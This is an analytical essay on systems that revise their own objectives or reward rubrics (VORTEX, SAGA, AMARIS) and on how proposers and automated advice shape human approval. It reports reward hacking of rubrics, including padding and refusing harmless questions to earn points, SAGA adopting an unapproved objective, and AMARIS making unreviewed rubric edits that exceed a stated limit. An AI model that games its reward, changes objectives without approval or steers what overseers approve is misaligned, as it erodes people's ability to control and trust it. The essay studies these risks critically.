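The teacher was a script that always picked the clip with the higher true score, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a standard that already exists in full and never changes. It doesn't show how well the method would work with a teacher who contradicts herself, tires after 300 questions or changes her mind because of what she has seen. It also can't show whether the choice of clips would influence her, although the software selects pairs on which its estimates differ. Human judges differ even on simple footage. In *A Bird's-Eye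 View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between the two raters' judgments was 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task but only 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally.

The software also changed the reward function to fit the script's answers about behaviour, without the script ever approving the function itself. A manager who compares 500 pairs of case files doesn't, by doing so, agree to the weight that a program infers from the answers.

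### Where slopes mislead

Even with a sound standard, the agency has to estimate the slope from a limited number of cases. It might run one office at a weight of 0.7 and another at 0.65. The true rating is 0.0275 lower at 0.7, which implies a slope of −0.55. But if each measured rating has a standard error of 0.02, the slope has a standard error of about 0.57, so the agency can barely tell which direction is better.

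Running the second office at 0.5 reduces that standard error to 0.14. But the expected slope between the two offices is −0.4, while the slope at 0.7 is −0.6, because the first figure averages over a wide stretch of the curve. Saxena and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing σ: a smaller value gives a more accurate approximation but magnifies sampling noise.

Gaur and colleagues point out that a program can follow the consequences of a policy only for a limited time, which biases its gradient. More cases won't remove this bias. With constant rewards and a discount of 1% per step, the first 50 steps contain only about 40% of the total value. In a benefits office, faster decisions show up within days, but wrongful refusals may take a year to reach a panel, so an early estimate tends to favour speed. The software could wait for the appeals or predict them from early signs, though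 the prediction then becomes another proxy.

A gradient also gives only the slope at the current weight. Suppose the outer standard has a second, lower peak at 0.85, because very fast decisions stop claimants from phoning to chase their files. If the slope at 0.7 leads up to that peak, the software will climb it and never reach the better one at 0.4. Sorg and colleagues proved that their method converges, but typically to a local optimum like this. Starting from several different weights helps and is easy in a simulation, but in an agency each start has to be tried on real claimants.

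Some objectives give no useful slope. If the agency scored its plans by wx + (1 − w)(1 − x), without the logarithms, the best plan would put all staff time into speed for any weight above 0.5 and none for any weight below it. At 0.7, a small change in the weight doesn't change the plan, so the hypergradient is zero even though the plan is very poor. The plan jumps at 0.5, so it has no derivative there. Saxena and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that the chosen solution responds smoothly to small changes in the objective.

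*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) does not make that assumption. During training, its method replaces each reward with a random value that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.6 becomes +2 with probability 0.65 and −2 with probability 0.35. A change in the objective then affects training only through these known probabilities, so the method can estimate from completed training runs how the expected result would change, without differentiating through the training. However, the bound on the number of samples grows steeply, increasing by a factor of 100 million when the tolerance at both levels is ten times stricter.

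None of these methods can add a criterion that the formula lacks, such as the number of interviews a claimant has to attend, so systems that invent new criteria have to use other methods.

### Written criticism as a gradient

People can often describe what they want in words but not as a formula. A text gradient is written criticism that directs the next edit of a text. In TextGrad, a system that popularised the idea, a language model criticises an output, and the software passes the criticism back to the prompts and intermediate steps that produced the output so that a model can revise them. For the agency, a text gradient might be "panels overturn too many complex decisions, so give thoroughness more weight". This suggests a direction and perhaps a rough size for the change, but it isn't a computed derivative.

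Xiong and Tambe (2026), in *VORTEX*, apply the idea to the allocation of scarce resources. An organisation keeps its existing objective and its existing planning software, and a manager states an additional preference in ordinary language. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model turns the preference into small bonuses or penalties for different groups.
2. The planning software adds these to the original objective, finds the best plan and runs it.
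3. The system compares the results with the previous round and writes feedback. In one example, the original score fell from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage of a target group rose from 22% to 27.5%, and the feedback advised a larger bonus for patients under 25.
4. The system appends that feedback to the prompt for the next round.

The main test simulated a maternal health programme that could phone up to 400 of 800 mothers in each round. Under the original objective, 78% of the calls went to mothers with high incomes. When the manager's stated preference favoured mothers with low incomes, they received 75% of the calls. Every preference that Xiong and Tambe tried reduced the programme's original score. They also compared VORTEX with a system in which a language model writes the entire reward. Over five rounds, VORTEX raised coverage steadily and kept most of the original score, while the other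 system's results fluctuated widely. A second simulation, of anti-poaching patrols, divided 100 patrols among 400 areas of a park.

The sample request was to "slightly prefer" a group. The health planner would have to judge whether an increase from 22% to 75% is slight, but the simulation did not include a planner.

A log in the longer preprint of *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) shows how a text gradient can go wrong. The task was to raise coverage of older mothers to 50%. In the first round, coverage reached 53.3% and the log recorded success, but the feedback still recommended a larger bonus "to reach 50% coverage". In the second round, the language model left its bonuses unchanged, coverage was 54%, and the same recommendation appeared. The original score fell by 14.2 points between the rounds. The system reported this as a change in performance, but it was presumably noise, since the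 bonuses were identical.

Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges if the planning software always finds the best plan, the measure of distance from the preferred allocation is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points), and the written feedback gives an estimate of the true gradient with little or no bias and limited noise. They call the last of these assumptions the most critical, and advice to keep increasing a bonus after reaching the target is hard to reconcile with it. In the agency example, feedback that always added 0.4 to the slope, in favour of speed, would change it from −2(x − 0.4) to −2(x − 0.6). The weight would then settle at 0.6, as it did under the faulty measure.

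The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. The plan will be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan can improve on it in one respect without doing worse in another. In the agency, every division of staff time between speed and thoroughness is Pareto-optimal, including 0.4, 0.7 and 0.99. The proof assumes that the language model's interpretation of the preference corresponds to some fixed trade-off between the two aims. Xiong and Tambe present it as an advantage that managers don't have to specify a weight, but the weight still exists and the managers never see it. An approver could ask the system to estimate the weight and report it with each proposal.

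### What to include with a proposed weight

A bare recommendation to "change the weight to 0.6" omits most of what the calculation produced. The manager needs to know the direction of the change and the outer standard used to judge it an improvement, since a different standard could reverse that direction.

The size of the change needs its own explanation because it depends partly on the step size, which somebody chose. If the agency expressed its weight as a percentage, the hypergradient would be −0.006 per percentage point, and the same step size of 0.25 would move the weight by 0.0015 points instead of 15. A designer may also want to discourage large revisions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) penalizes the distance between the new reward function and the original one. If the agency does something similar by subtracting (w − 0.7)² from its outer standard, the best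 weight becomes 0.55, halfway between the old weight and the one the approver would choose. Such a penalty protects the agency against rash changes, but it also favors the old weight, which may have been a poor choice.

A proposed weight should be reported with its uncertainty. With offices at 0.7 and 0.5, the estimated slope is −0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.68 to −0.12. A step size of 0.25 then gives a proposed weight of 0.6, with a range of 0.53 to 0.67. This range covers only sampling error and doesn't include the chance that the outer standard is wrong.

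The last item is the range over which the estimate holds. Even an exact slope at 0.7 becomes a poor guide further away:

| Proposed weight | Gain predicted from the slope at 0.7 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0 |

The proposal should therefore list the weights the agency has tried, the kinds of files it tried them on, and how long it waited for appeals. If no office has used a weight below 0.5, the software has no data on the effects of lower weights, and a manager who wants to go lower should ask for another trial first.

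## Language models that write new objectives

Researchers have begun using language models to come up with criteria that a formula lacks. The models read a description of what people want, examine the results so far and write new scoring criteria as computer code or a rubric.

A system that can write new aims can change an objective in more ways than one that only adjusts weights. Suppose the software proposes a third aim, explaining decisions clearly to claimants, with a weight of 0.2. To keep the weights adding up to one, it scales speed down from 0.7 to 0.56 and thoroughness from 0.3 to 0.24. With the logarithmic formula, the best share of staff time for each aim still equals its weight, so staff would spend a fifth less time on checking. A manager who approved the new aim would also be approving that cut, perhaps without noticing.

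Redefining a criterion is even harder to notice. If the meaning of "thorough" changes from "a second caseworker has read the file" to "the file contains a completed checklist", the agency rewards something different even though both weights stay the same.

### From a stated priority to a reward function

An early system of this kind came from public health. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs an automated call service with health information for pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of the women to keep them engaged, but there are too few workers to phone everyone. Planning software that chose whom to phone had already cut the drop in engagement by about 30% in real use. But its objective was fixed, and ARMMAN's priorities change when it enters a new region or the population shifts.

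Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, let a health planner state a new priority in ordinary language. A restless multi-armed bandit is a model of many people whose condition keeps changing whether or not anybody helps them, with only enough resources to help a few at a time. The system works in rounds:

1. A language model reads the request and a list of the facts recorded about each woman, then writes several candidate reward functions as code. A candidate might give 10 points for each engaged woman aged 20 to 25 with a high-school education.
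2. The software trains a calling policy on each candidate and runs the policy in a simulation.
3. It calculates how the resulting engagement is divided among age groups, education levels and income brackets.
4. The language model picks the candidate whose distribution best fits the request, and the software adds that candidate to the prompt for the next round.

The request was the only human input. The researchers had a "true" reward for scoring the finished policies, but the system couldn't use it during the search. Instead, the language model wrote the candidates and chose among them based on its own interpretation of the request. The planner did not have to approve the choice.

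A planner who doesn't read code can still judge a reward function by its simulated effects, which show who would benefit. The judgment depends on how those effects are summarized, however. Suppose one candidate keeps 500 women engaged, 150 of them with low incomes, and another keeps 300 engaged, 120 of them with low incomes. Asked to favour poorer women, a model that compares only the low-income shares, 30% and 40%, would choose the second candidate, although that candidate keeps fewer poorer women engaged.

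### How SAGA changes its objectives

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to laboratory science with SAGA, a system that designs molecules, materials and chemical processes. Scientists who use software for this work seldom know the right objectives at the start. They add criteria by trial and error, much as Armstrong and colleagues describe, and SAGA automates this process.

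A user writes a goal and some background, and can also supply initial objectives. Four modules then take turns:

- The planner compares the goal with the latest results and proposes objectives, each with a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and, if needed, a weight.
- The implementer turns each objective into a scoring program. If no existing program fits, it searches the web for methods, writes new code and tests it.
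- The optimiser generates candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best, over many rounds.
- The analyser studies the scores and the designs themselves, writes a report on what is going wrong, and recommends either changes or a halt.

The optimiser searches in the inner loop while the objectives stay fixed, and the outer loop changes the objectives. The loops are nested as in bilevel optimisation, but the analyser's report, a kind of text gradient, replaces the computed gradient. The planner and the analyser receive the written goal in every round, and the system does not revise it, so the goal is the nearest thing SAGA has to an outer standard.

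The implementer also influences which objectives are kept, because the planner has to revise the list when the implementer finds no reliable way to compute one. That is sensible engineering, but it favours objectives that are easy to calculate. In the benefits agency, a readability formula might replace "claimants understand the decision".

### The antibiotic experiment

For antibiotics, SAGA started with five objectives: high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, ease of synthesis and no structures found in known antibiotics. Du and colleagues compared the full system with its optimiser alone, using those starting objectives. The optimiser alone favoured predicted activity so strongly that its molecules scored much worse on drug-likeness, which measures how closely a molecule resembles successful medicines.

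The full system, running without human help, diagnosed this problem after the first round. Its analyser found that activity and drug-likeness were negatively correlated, and that 80% of the most active molecules contained primary amines, which the body breaks down quickly. The planner then introduced a stricter drug-likeness score and a new metabolic stability score. The stability score starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring and 0.18 for each unprotected phenol, with a further penalty for certain carbonyl groups.

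SAGA multiplied the scores together, so a new criterion could reverse a ranking. A molecule with an activity score of 0.6 and one of each of those three groups has a stability score of 0.55, so its product is 0.33. A molecule with an activity score of 0.45 and none of the groups has a product of 0.45, so it now ranks first if the two are otherwise equal. Experts later examined the stability score and confirmed it was correct. Still, the sizes of the penalties are choices about how much activity to give up for stability, just as w is a choice about speed and care.

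The comparison with the optimiser alone is uneven because its starting objectives left out drug-likeness, which the written goal asked for and the evaluation included. The experiment does show that SAGA can identify a stated goal that is missing from the objectives and write a workable criterion for it. In another test, REINVENT4, an existing molecule generator, did better with SAGA's final objectives than with the starting ones. This test is more telling because only the objectives changed, while the search method stayed the same.

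Of 28 compounds then tested in the laboratory, four cut the growth of *E. coli* by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with an agent that makes the bacterium's outer membrane more permeable. Only one of the four was minimally toxic to two human cell lines at the concentration needed to stop the bacteria. It was also structurally unlike known antibiotics. Du and colleagues describe it as a starting point whose potency and ability to enter the bacterium need more work.

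People and software produced these results together. The team looked for molecules similar to the generated ones that suppliers could make, rechecked them against the evaluation criteria, and had an expert choose among them by hand. One of the two sets came entirely from runs in which scientists worked alongside SAGA. The laboratory tested no molecules from the optimiser alone, so the hit rate doesn't measure how much the changing objectives contributed.

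### The nanobody experiment

The second laboratory test concerned nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Designers can compute many measures of how promising a binder is, but have little idea how to combine them. Du and colleagues tested 24 SAGA designs and found three that bound to the target. No single measure separated these three from the other designs at the usual level of statistical significance, but SAGA's composite score did (p = 0.03), meaning that a score unrelated to binding would separate them at least as strongly about 3% of the time.

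This evidence bears directly on whether the new objective was good, because binding in a laboratory is independent of the programs that SAGA used for scoring. But it rests on three binders, and one more or one fewer could change the result considerably. Showing that the composite predicts binding in general would require a new batch of designs, scored before anyone tested them.

SAGA also had less freedom here than the phrase "autonomously constructed" suggests. The instructions listed eight criteria that had to stay in every version, though the planner could add others and change the weights. A rule like this prevents deletion, but a criterion with a weight close to zero has almost no effect.

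### What people do in the three modes

SAGA can run with three degrees of human involvement. In co-pilot mode, scientists can accept or revise the planner's proposed objectives and the analyser's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and the planner then sets the next objectives without their review. In autopilot mode, the system runs by itself. Even in co-pilot mode, the implementer writes the scoring code on its own, so a scientist who approves "metabolic stability" has approved only a description of the objective, not the code that determines what the optimiser rewards.

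Autopilot often performed about as well as the other modes. In the antibiotic task, all three modes gave similar results. Du and colleagues attribute this to the modes arriving at much the same list of objectives, with drug-likeness appearing in the first round and later additions bringing no obvious improvement. For superhard materials, autopilot was comparable on all five measures. For DNA sequences that switch genes on in liver cells, it roughly matched the human-assisted runs on specificity and did better on diversity and stability. In chemical process design, however, some individual scores varied more when people were less involved.

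Human involvement still matters, because people had already done a great deal before autopilot started. They wrote the goal and the background notes and chose the starting objectives, and chemists set the pass marks for the antibiotics. Every mode begins with the same detailed brief, so it isn't surprising that a scientist who looks in between rounds has little to add.

The scientists in these runs also mostly contributed ideas. In the nanobody co-pilot run, a person asked for a helix in one of the binding loops, saw that this didn't guarantee contact with the target, and added a criterion for contact. In semi-pilot mode, a person complained that the predicted structures looked unreliable, and SAGA turned the complaint into a similar helix criterion and new weights. Both contributions are useful, but an approver also has to reject proposals.

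None of the comparisons between modes tests that. They score finished designs, and a reviewer's ability to reject a bad objective affects those scores only if a bad objective is proposed. If 2% of all proposals are seriously flawed and a run involves 15 proposals, about 74% of runs will contain no flawed proposal, and in those runs a perfect reviewer and an absent one will get the same results. A direct test would insert objectives that look reasonable but lead to bad designs, then count how many of these the scientists reject and how many sound objectives they reject.

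In a task to design magnets with low supply-chain risk, the users had specified a standard index of supply concentration as the measure of risk. In the third round, SAGA, running in semi-pilot mode, introduced a different index without approval. The new index directly penalises rare-earth elements, and Du and colleagues suggest that it may be better than the original. Perhaps it is, but a magnet that avoids rare earths can still depend on a single supplier for something else, and the users should decide whether that matters.

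### A rubric that changes during training

SAGA revises its objectives a few times per project. AMARIS (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises its own hundreds of times while a language model is being trained. The training uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A second language model scores each answer against these criteria, and the total becomes the reward.

After each training step, AMARIS checks every answer in the batch for signs that the model is gaming the rubric, such as padding answers or refusing harmless requests, and looks for criteria that might be encouraging this. It combines these diagnoses into a summary of the step, then stores the diagnoses, the summary and records of earlier edits in a permanent memory. Before changing the rubric, it retrieves the four most recent summaries and runs about ten searches for older evidence, for example on whether a similar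 fix has backfired.

Three full training runs produced 3,480 edits of six kinds:

| Edit | Share of all edits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight | 31.8% | Changes how much a criterion counts |
| Update | 29.3% | Rewrites the text of a criterion |
| Create | 15.6% | Adds a criterion |
| Split | 8.4% | Divides one criterion into several |
| Delete | 8.2% | Removes a criterion |
| Merge | 6.8% | Combines overlapping criteria |

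Roughly two-thirds of the edits therefore changed the criteria themselves, which a system limited to adjusting weights could not do.

In one medical example, a user who had missed a dose of amoxicillin asked whether to double the next one, and the model refused to advise. The rubric rewarded answers that avoided "definitive dosing changes" when the context was insufficient, so refusing was a safe way to earn points. AMARIS rewrote this criterion to permit widely accepted, low-risk guidance. It also added a reward for giving such guidance with warning signs and a penalty for refusing harmless questions. It kept the penalty narrow because its memory recorded that an earlier, broader one had led to overly direct answers about dangerous doses. The revised answer told the user not to double the dose and when to seek care.

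This is plainly an improvement for the patient. But the rewritten criterion kept its weight of 1.00, so a reviewer who compared only the weights would not have seen that the rule on what medical advice the model may give had become more permissive. Wu and colleagues describe no step at which a doctor or anyone else approves an edit.

### Anchors and gains

AMARIS's one built-in restraint is a set of "anchor" criteria, which the updating model may not alter and which keep the trained model from straying too far. However, an anchor's influence still depends on the weights of the other criteria. In a chemistry example, the anchor gave 1 point for the correct final answer, while three overlapping criteria gave 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8 points for presenting the answer in a proper block. AMARIS merged those three into one criterion worth their sum, 3.5 points. A wrong answer in a tidy block could therefore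 earn 3.5 points, while a correct one that appeared in several places could earn as little as 1. The prompt also set a "hard" limit of 5 on the total of the positive weights, but the total in this example was 5.7 after the edit.

The mix of editable criteria also changed during training. The average number of correctness criteria fell from 5.95 to 3.85 and the number of safety criteria from 4.0 to 2.2, while the number of bonus criteria, such as giving examples or alternative perspectives, rose from about 1 to 6.55. The mix changed because the model had mastered the basics and needed harder targets. That makes sense for teaching, though a skill that no longer earns much reward may also fade. These counts exclude the anchors and don't account for how each criterion was weighted, so they don't establish that correctness and safety mattered less to the final score.

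The trained models improved, and AMARIS scored higher than the best rival method on each test. It scored 41.6 against 38.8 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; 36.0 against 33.0 on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations; and 37.2 against 35.0 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The rivals included methods with fixed rubrics and one that refines its rubrics during training. AMARIS reversed its own recent edits 36% less often with memory switched on than with it off.

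Wu and colleagues then asked whether the rubric has to keep changing at all, using a single rubric for all questions:

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised during training, without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| AMARIS's final rubric, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| AMARIS, revised throughout | 41.2 | 35.5 |

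Nearly all the benefit came from having the final rubric. Continual revision added a further 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is less than one question out of 198 and smaller than the variation between repeated tests of a single trained model.

### When the rubric is the problem

A higher rubric score is useful only if the rubric captures what people want. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it may not. They trained models on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics, and distinguished two ways a score can rise without the answers improving.

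One is that the judge makes mistakes. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge in the medical runs, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With a much better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judge made the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly. It gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, and accepted material that was on the right topic but missed the point.

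AMARIS also uses the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by default to score answers, and both projects trained mainly the same base model. AMARIS therefore probably gives false credit at a similar rate, unless its rewritten criteria are easier to judge.

The rubric can also leave something out, and a better judge doesn't solve this. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained about one point in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.1 in relevance and nearly three in conciseness.

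Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics is the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but listing every way it could go wrong is nearly impossible. Suppose the benefits agency scored its decision letters out of 10, with one point for each of nine required items and one for containing no false statements. A letter with every item and a false statement would score 9, while a truthful letter that omitted two items would score 8.

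The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and the panel consists of language models. The panel agrees with human experts on single criteria about as well as the experts agree with one another, but that doesn't show that its overall preferences are reliable.

These experiments used fixed rubrics, so they don't show that AMARIS has the same fault. AMARIS checks for padding and often adds criteria for conciseness, which should help, but its growing set of bonus criteria mostly rewards additional content. The gain on HealthBench is the most doubtful, because HealthBench grades with rubrics and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same disagreement between the two kinds of judging there. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is less doubtful because its questions have known answers.

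They also tested a warning sign that is easy to compute: how likely the model is, without seeing the rubric, to produce the answers it gives when the rubric is in its instructions. With the weak judge, this measure levelled off or fell around when real progress stopped, while the training score kept rising. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but it would not reveal an incomplete rubric, because a model can learn a bad rubric as thoroughly as a good one.

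### Better criteria and the authority to adopt them

These systems show that language models can write criteria that improve results, sometimes on independent measures such as a laboratory test or an exam. In every case, people had chosen the measure beforehand. The experiments provide much less guidance on who may adopt a new criterion when people haven't yet decided what they want.

Li and colleagues distinguish discovering what a principal meant from changing it. SAGA's drug-likeness score is mostly discovery, since the brief included a request for drug-like molecules. The rewritten rule on medication is harder to classify. The people who wrote the original rule may always have wanted the model to answer simple questions about missed doses, or they may have accepted some unhelpful refusals so that it would never give dangerous advice. The training results don't show which is true, and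 a higher score on HealthBench doesn't give AMARIS the authority to decide.

A person could not realistically approve each edit, because a run of AMARIS makes about 1,160 edits in about 80 hours, or one every four minutes. But the final rubric works almost as well when it is fixed from the start, so a developer could let AMARIS finish a run, have a person review the final rubric, and train a new model on the approved version. Although this would require a second training run, the reviewer would read about two dozen criteria instead of a thousand edits, and would have a fair chance of noticing that the rubric rewards a tidy answer more than a correct one.

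## How the choice of proposals shapes what is approved

A reviewer who receives one finished rubric can adopt it or keep the old one. Another rubric might have suited the reviewer better, but the system that ran the search chose which one to present. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied the power to choose the proposal. In their simplest model, this power lets the proposer influence the outcome even if the approver is fully informed and nobody lies.

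### The only offer on the table

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. Officials propose a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If the proposal fails, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Residents can't propose their own budget, so they approve anything they like at least as much as the fallback. Officials who want to spend as much as possible therefore propose the largest budget that a majority will accept. Romer and Rosenthal call the party with this power the "agenda setter".

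The benefits agency can end up in the same position. Suppose the manager judges a weight on speed by its distance from the ideal, 0.4. The present weight of 0.7 is 0.3 away, so the manager will accept anything from 0.1 to 0.7. (Under the agency's logarithmic score, the lower limit would be about 0.15.) Suppose also that the software rates weights by the share of decisions that panels overturn. This proxy favours low weights on speed, because more checking means fewer errors. The acceptable proposal that scores best is therefore just inside the manager's lower limit, say 0.11.

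The manager compares 0.11 with 0.7, finds 0.11 slightly better and approves it. Staff time on speed drops from 70% to 11%, yet the distance from the manager's ideal falls only from 0.30 to 0.29, because the agency is now too slow by almost as much as it was too hasty before.

A veto still gives some protection. If the proxy favoured weights above 0.7, the manager would refuse every such proposal and lose nothing. The danger comes from proposals that move in the right direction but go too far.

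How far a proposer can overshoot depends on the fallback. If the present weight were 0.5, the manager would accept only a new weight between 0.3 and 0.5, so the same software could get no lower than 0.3. The worse the present objective, the worse the replacement a manager will accept. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916. Other things being equal, districts that spent less in 1916 should later approve larger budgets.

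They also concluded that "zero-base" budgeting, which required agencies to justify their spending from nothing, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain. If legislators want a programme to survive, the threat of a zero budget makes them accept a larger budget than they otherwise would. A benefits agency would make a similar mistake if its weights expired every year and a rejected proposal left it with no plan.

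### Amendments and menus

A right to amend removes the setter's advantage, at least when the manager knows the right weight. The software proposes 0.11, the manager changes it to 0.4, and the agency adopts 0.4. Competition between proposers has a similar effect. If a second program with the opposite bias can respond to 0.11 by proposing 0.6, the manager prefers 0.6. The first program can then win by proposing 0.25, and the offers move towards 0.4.

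Amendment can also discourage proposals. Suppose the software's proxy peaks at a weight of 0.6. The present weight of 0.7 is closer to that peak than 0.4 is, so if the software predicts that the manager will amend every proposal to 0.4, it does better on its proxy by proposing nothing. The manager therefore needs the power to open a review as well as to amend proposals.

Offering several options looks like a concession, but a self-interested proposer may gain from it. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, analyse a proposer who doesn't know what the approver wants. In the agency, let the proposer think there is a two-thirds chance that the manager's ideal is 0.6 and a one-third chance that it is 0.4. A manager with an ideal of 0.6 accepts only weights from 0.5 to 0.7. For a proposer that favours the lowest possible weight, the choices compare as follows:

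| Offer | Result if the ideal is 0.6 | Result if the ideal is 0.4 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 only | 0.70 (rejected) | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 only | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.51 or 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The proposer's average is lowest with the menu, and a manager whose ideal is 0.4 ends up 0.10 away from that ideal instead of 0.29.

Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, the proposer's best menu contains every option between the status quo and its own ideal. The approver then often gets exactly what she wants. One sufficient condition is that the approver is less likely to want a large change than a small one. But the proposer offers less choice when it expects the approver to share its aims. If it knows the approver's ideal exactly, Romer and Rosenthal's model applies, and the proposer gains nothing from offering a menu. The approver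 can therefore be protected by the proposer's uncertainty about what she wants.

More options do not necessarily give an approver much more choice. A menu of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.07 leaves the manager no better off than the single offer did. If the approver is a board, the order of the votes may matter too. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, although the limits of that power were still unknown.

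### A proposer with no aims of its own

Romer and Rosenthal wrote about human setters, such as a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the community needs more education. They assume that the setter wants the largest possible budget, knows exactly what voters will accept, and faces a single vote.

Planning software has no wishes, but a proxy can take the place of the superintendent's, because a search for the lowest overturn rate will favour low weights just as reliably. But the search doesn't account for the manager's limits. If the proxy peaks at 0.05, the software proposes 0.05, the manager refuses, and the weight stays at 0.7. If it peaks at 0.2, the manager accepts and ends up 0.2 from the ideal.

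Against a proposer like this, a veto works much better. If proposals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the manager accepts the 60% that lie between 0.1 and 0.7. These are on average 0.15 from the ideal, half the original distance. To propose 0.11 other than by luck, the software would need information about what the manager will approve, which it might get from training on past approvals.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know what they want. This is the assumption that fits the agency worst, because the manager may form a view only after reading the software's report. If the manager believes the best weight is m and the present weight is q, the lowest weight the manager will accept is 2m − q. A report that moves m from 0.4 to 0.35 lowers that limit from 0.1 to zero. The limit moves twice as far as the manager's opinion, so even advice that shifts the manager's judgment modestly can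 greatly widen the range of proposals that pass.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

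These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a prediction from a working AI system. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA test.

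The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong prediction. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Some of the reversals might have happened anyway, because visual estimates vary from one sitting to the next. The experts did not repeat the task unaided, so the study can't show how many.

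The 7% is much smaller than the drop among the radiologists partly because it is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right. If an AI is rarely wrong, the rate of harmful reversals can be low even if people follow nearly all of its mistakes.

### Seeing the advice first

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure the effect of advice with a simple average:

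final judgment = (1 − a) × own estimate + a × advice

where a is the weight of the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. If the manager privately favours 0.4 and then reads a recommendation of 0.11, a 30% pull gives 0.31 and a 54% pull gives 0.24. The right to amend is worth less if the amendment starts from the software's number.

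Moving about halfway towards an adviser's view is often sensible when the adviser is well-intentioned and has reached that view independently. In the pathology experiment, the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and it had more when time was short. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided answers, relied on the prediction less.

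*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's rating before or after making their own judgment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system rated the first two cases correctly and the last one wrongly. Roughly half the participants saw its rating before giving their own judgment, and the others judged first.

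Seeing advice early helps when the advice is good and harms when it is bad. On the misleading case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. On the other two cases, where the AI's ratings were correct, 63.2% of those who had already seen them judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

Judging first also gave little lasting protection. Once those participants saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%. The other group scored 34.2% at that step, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 150 participants, only 25 endorsed the AI's wrong answer, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the two. A count of how often people agree with a system would miss the influence behind these compromise answers.

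A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, measured guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI pointed to guilt, people who saw the AI's rating first gave an average score of 28.2, while those who judged first gave 18.1. Seeing the rating first presumably didn't change most people's verdicts, but a ten-point shift matters more when an approver is choosing a number than when the decision is yes or no.

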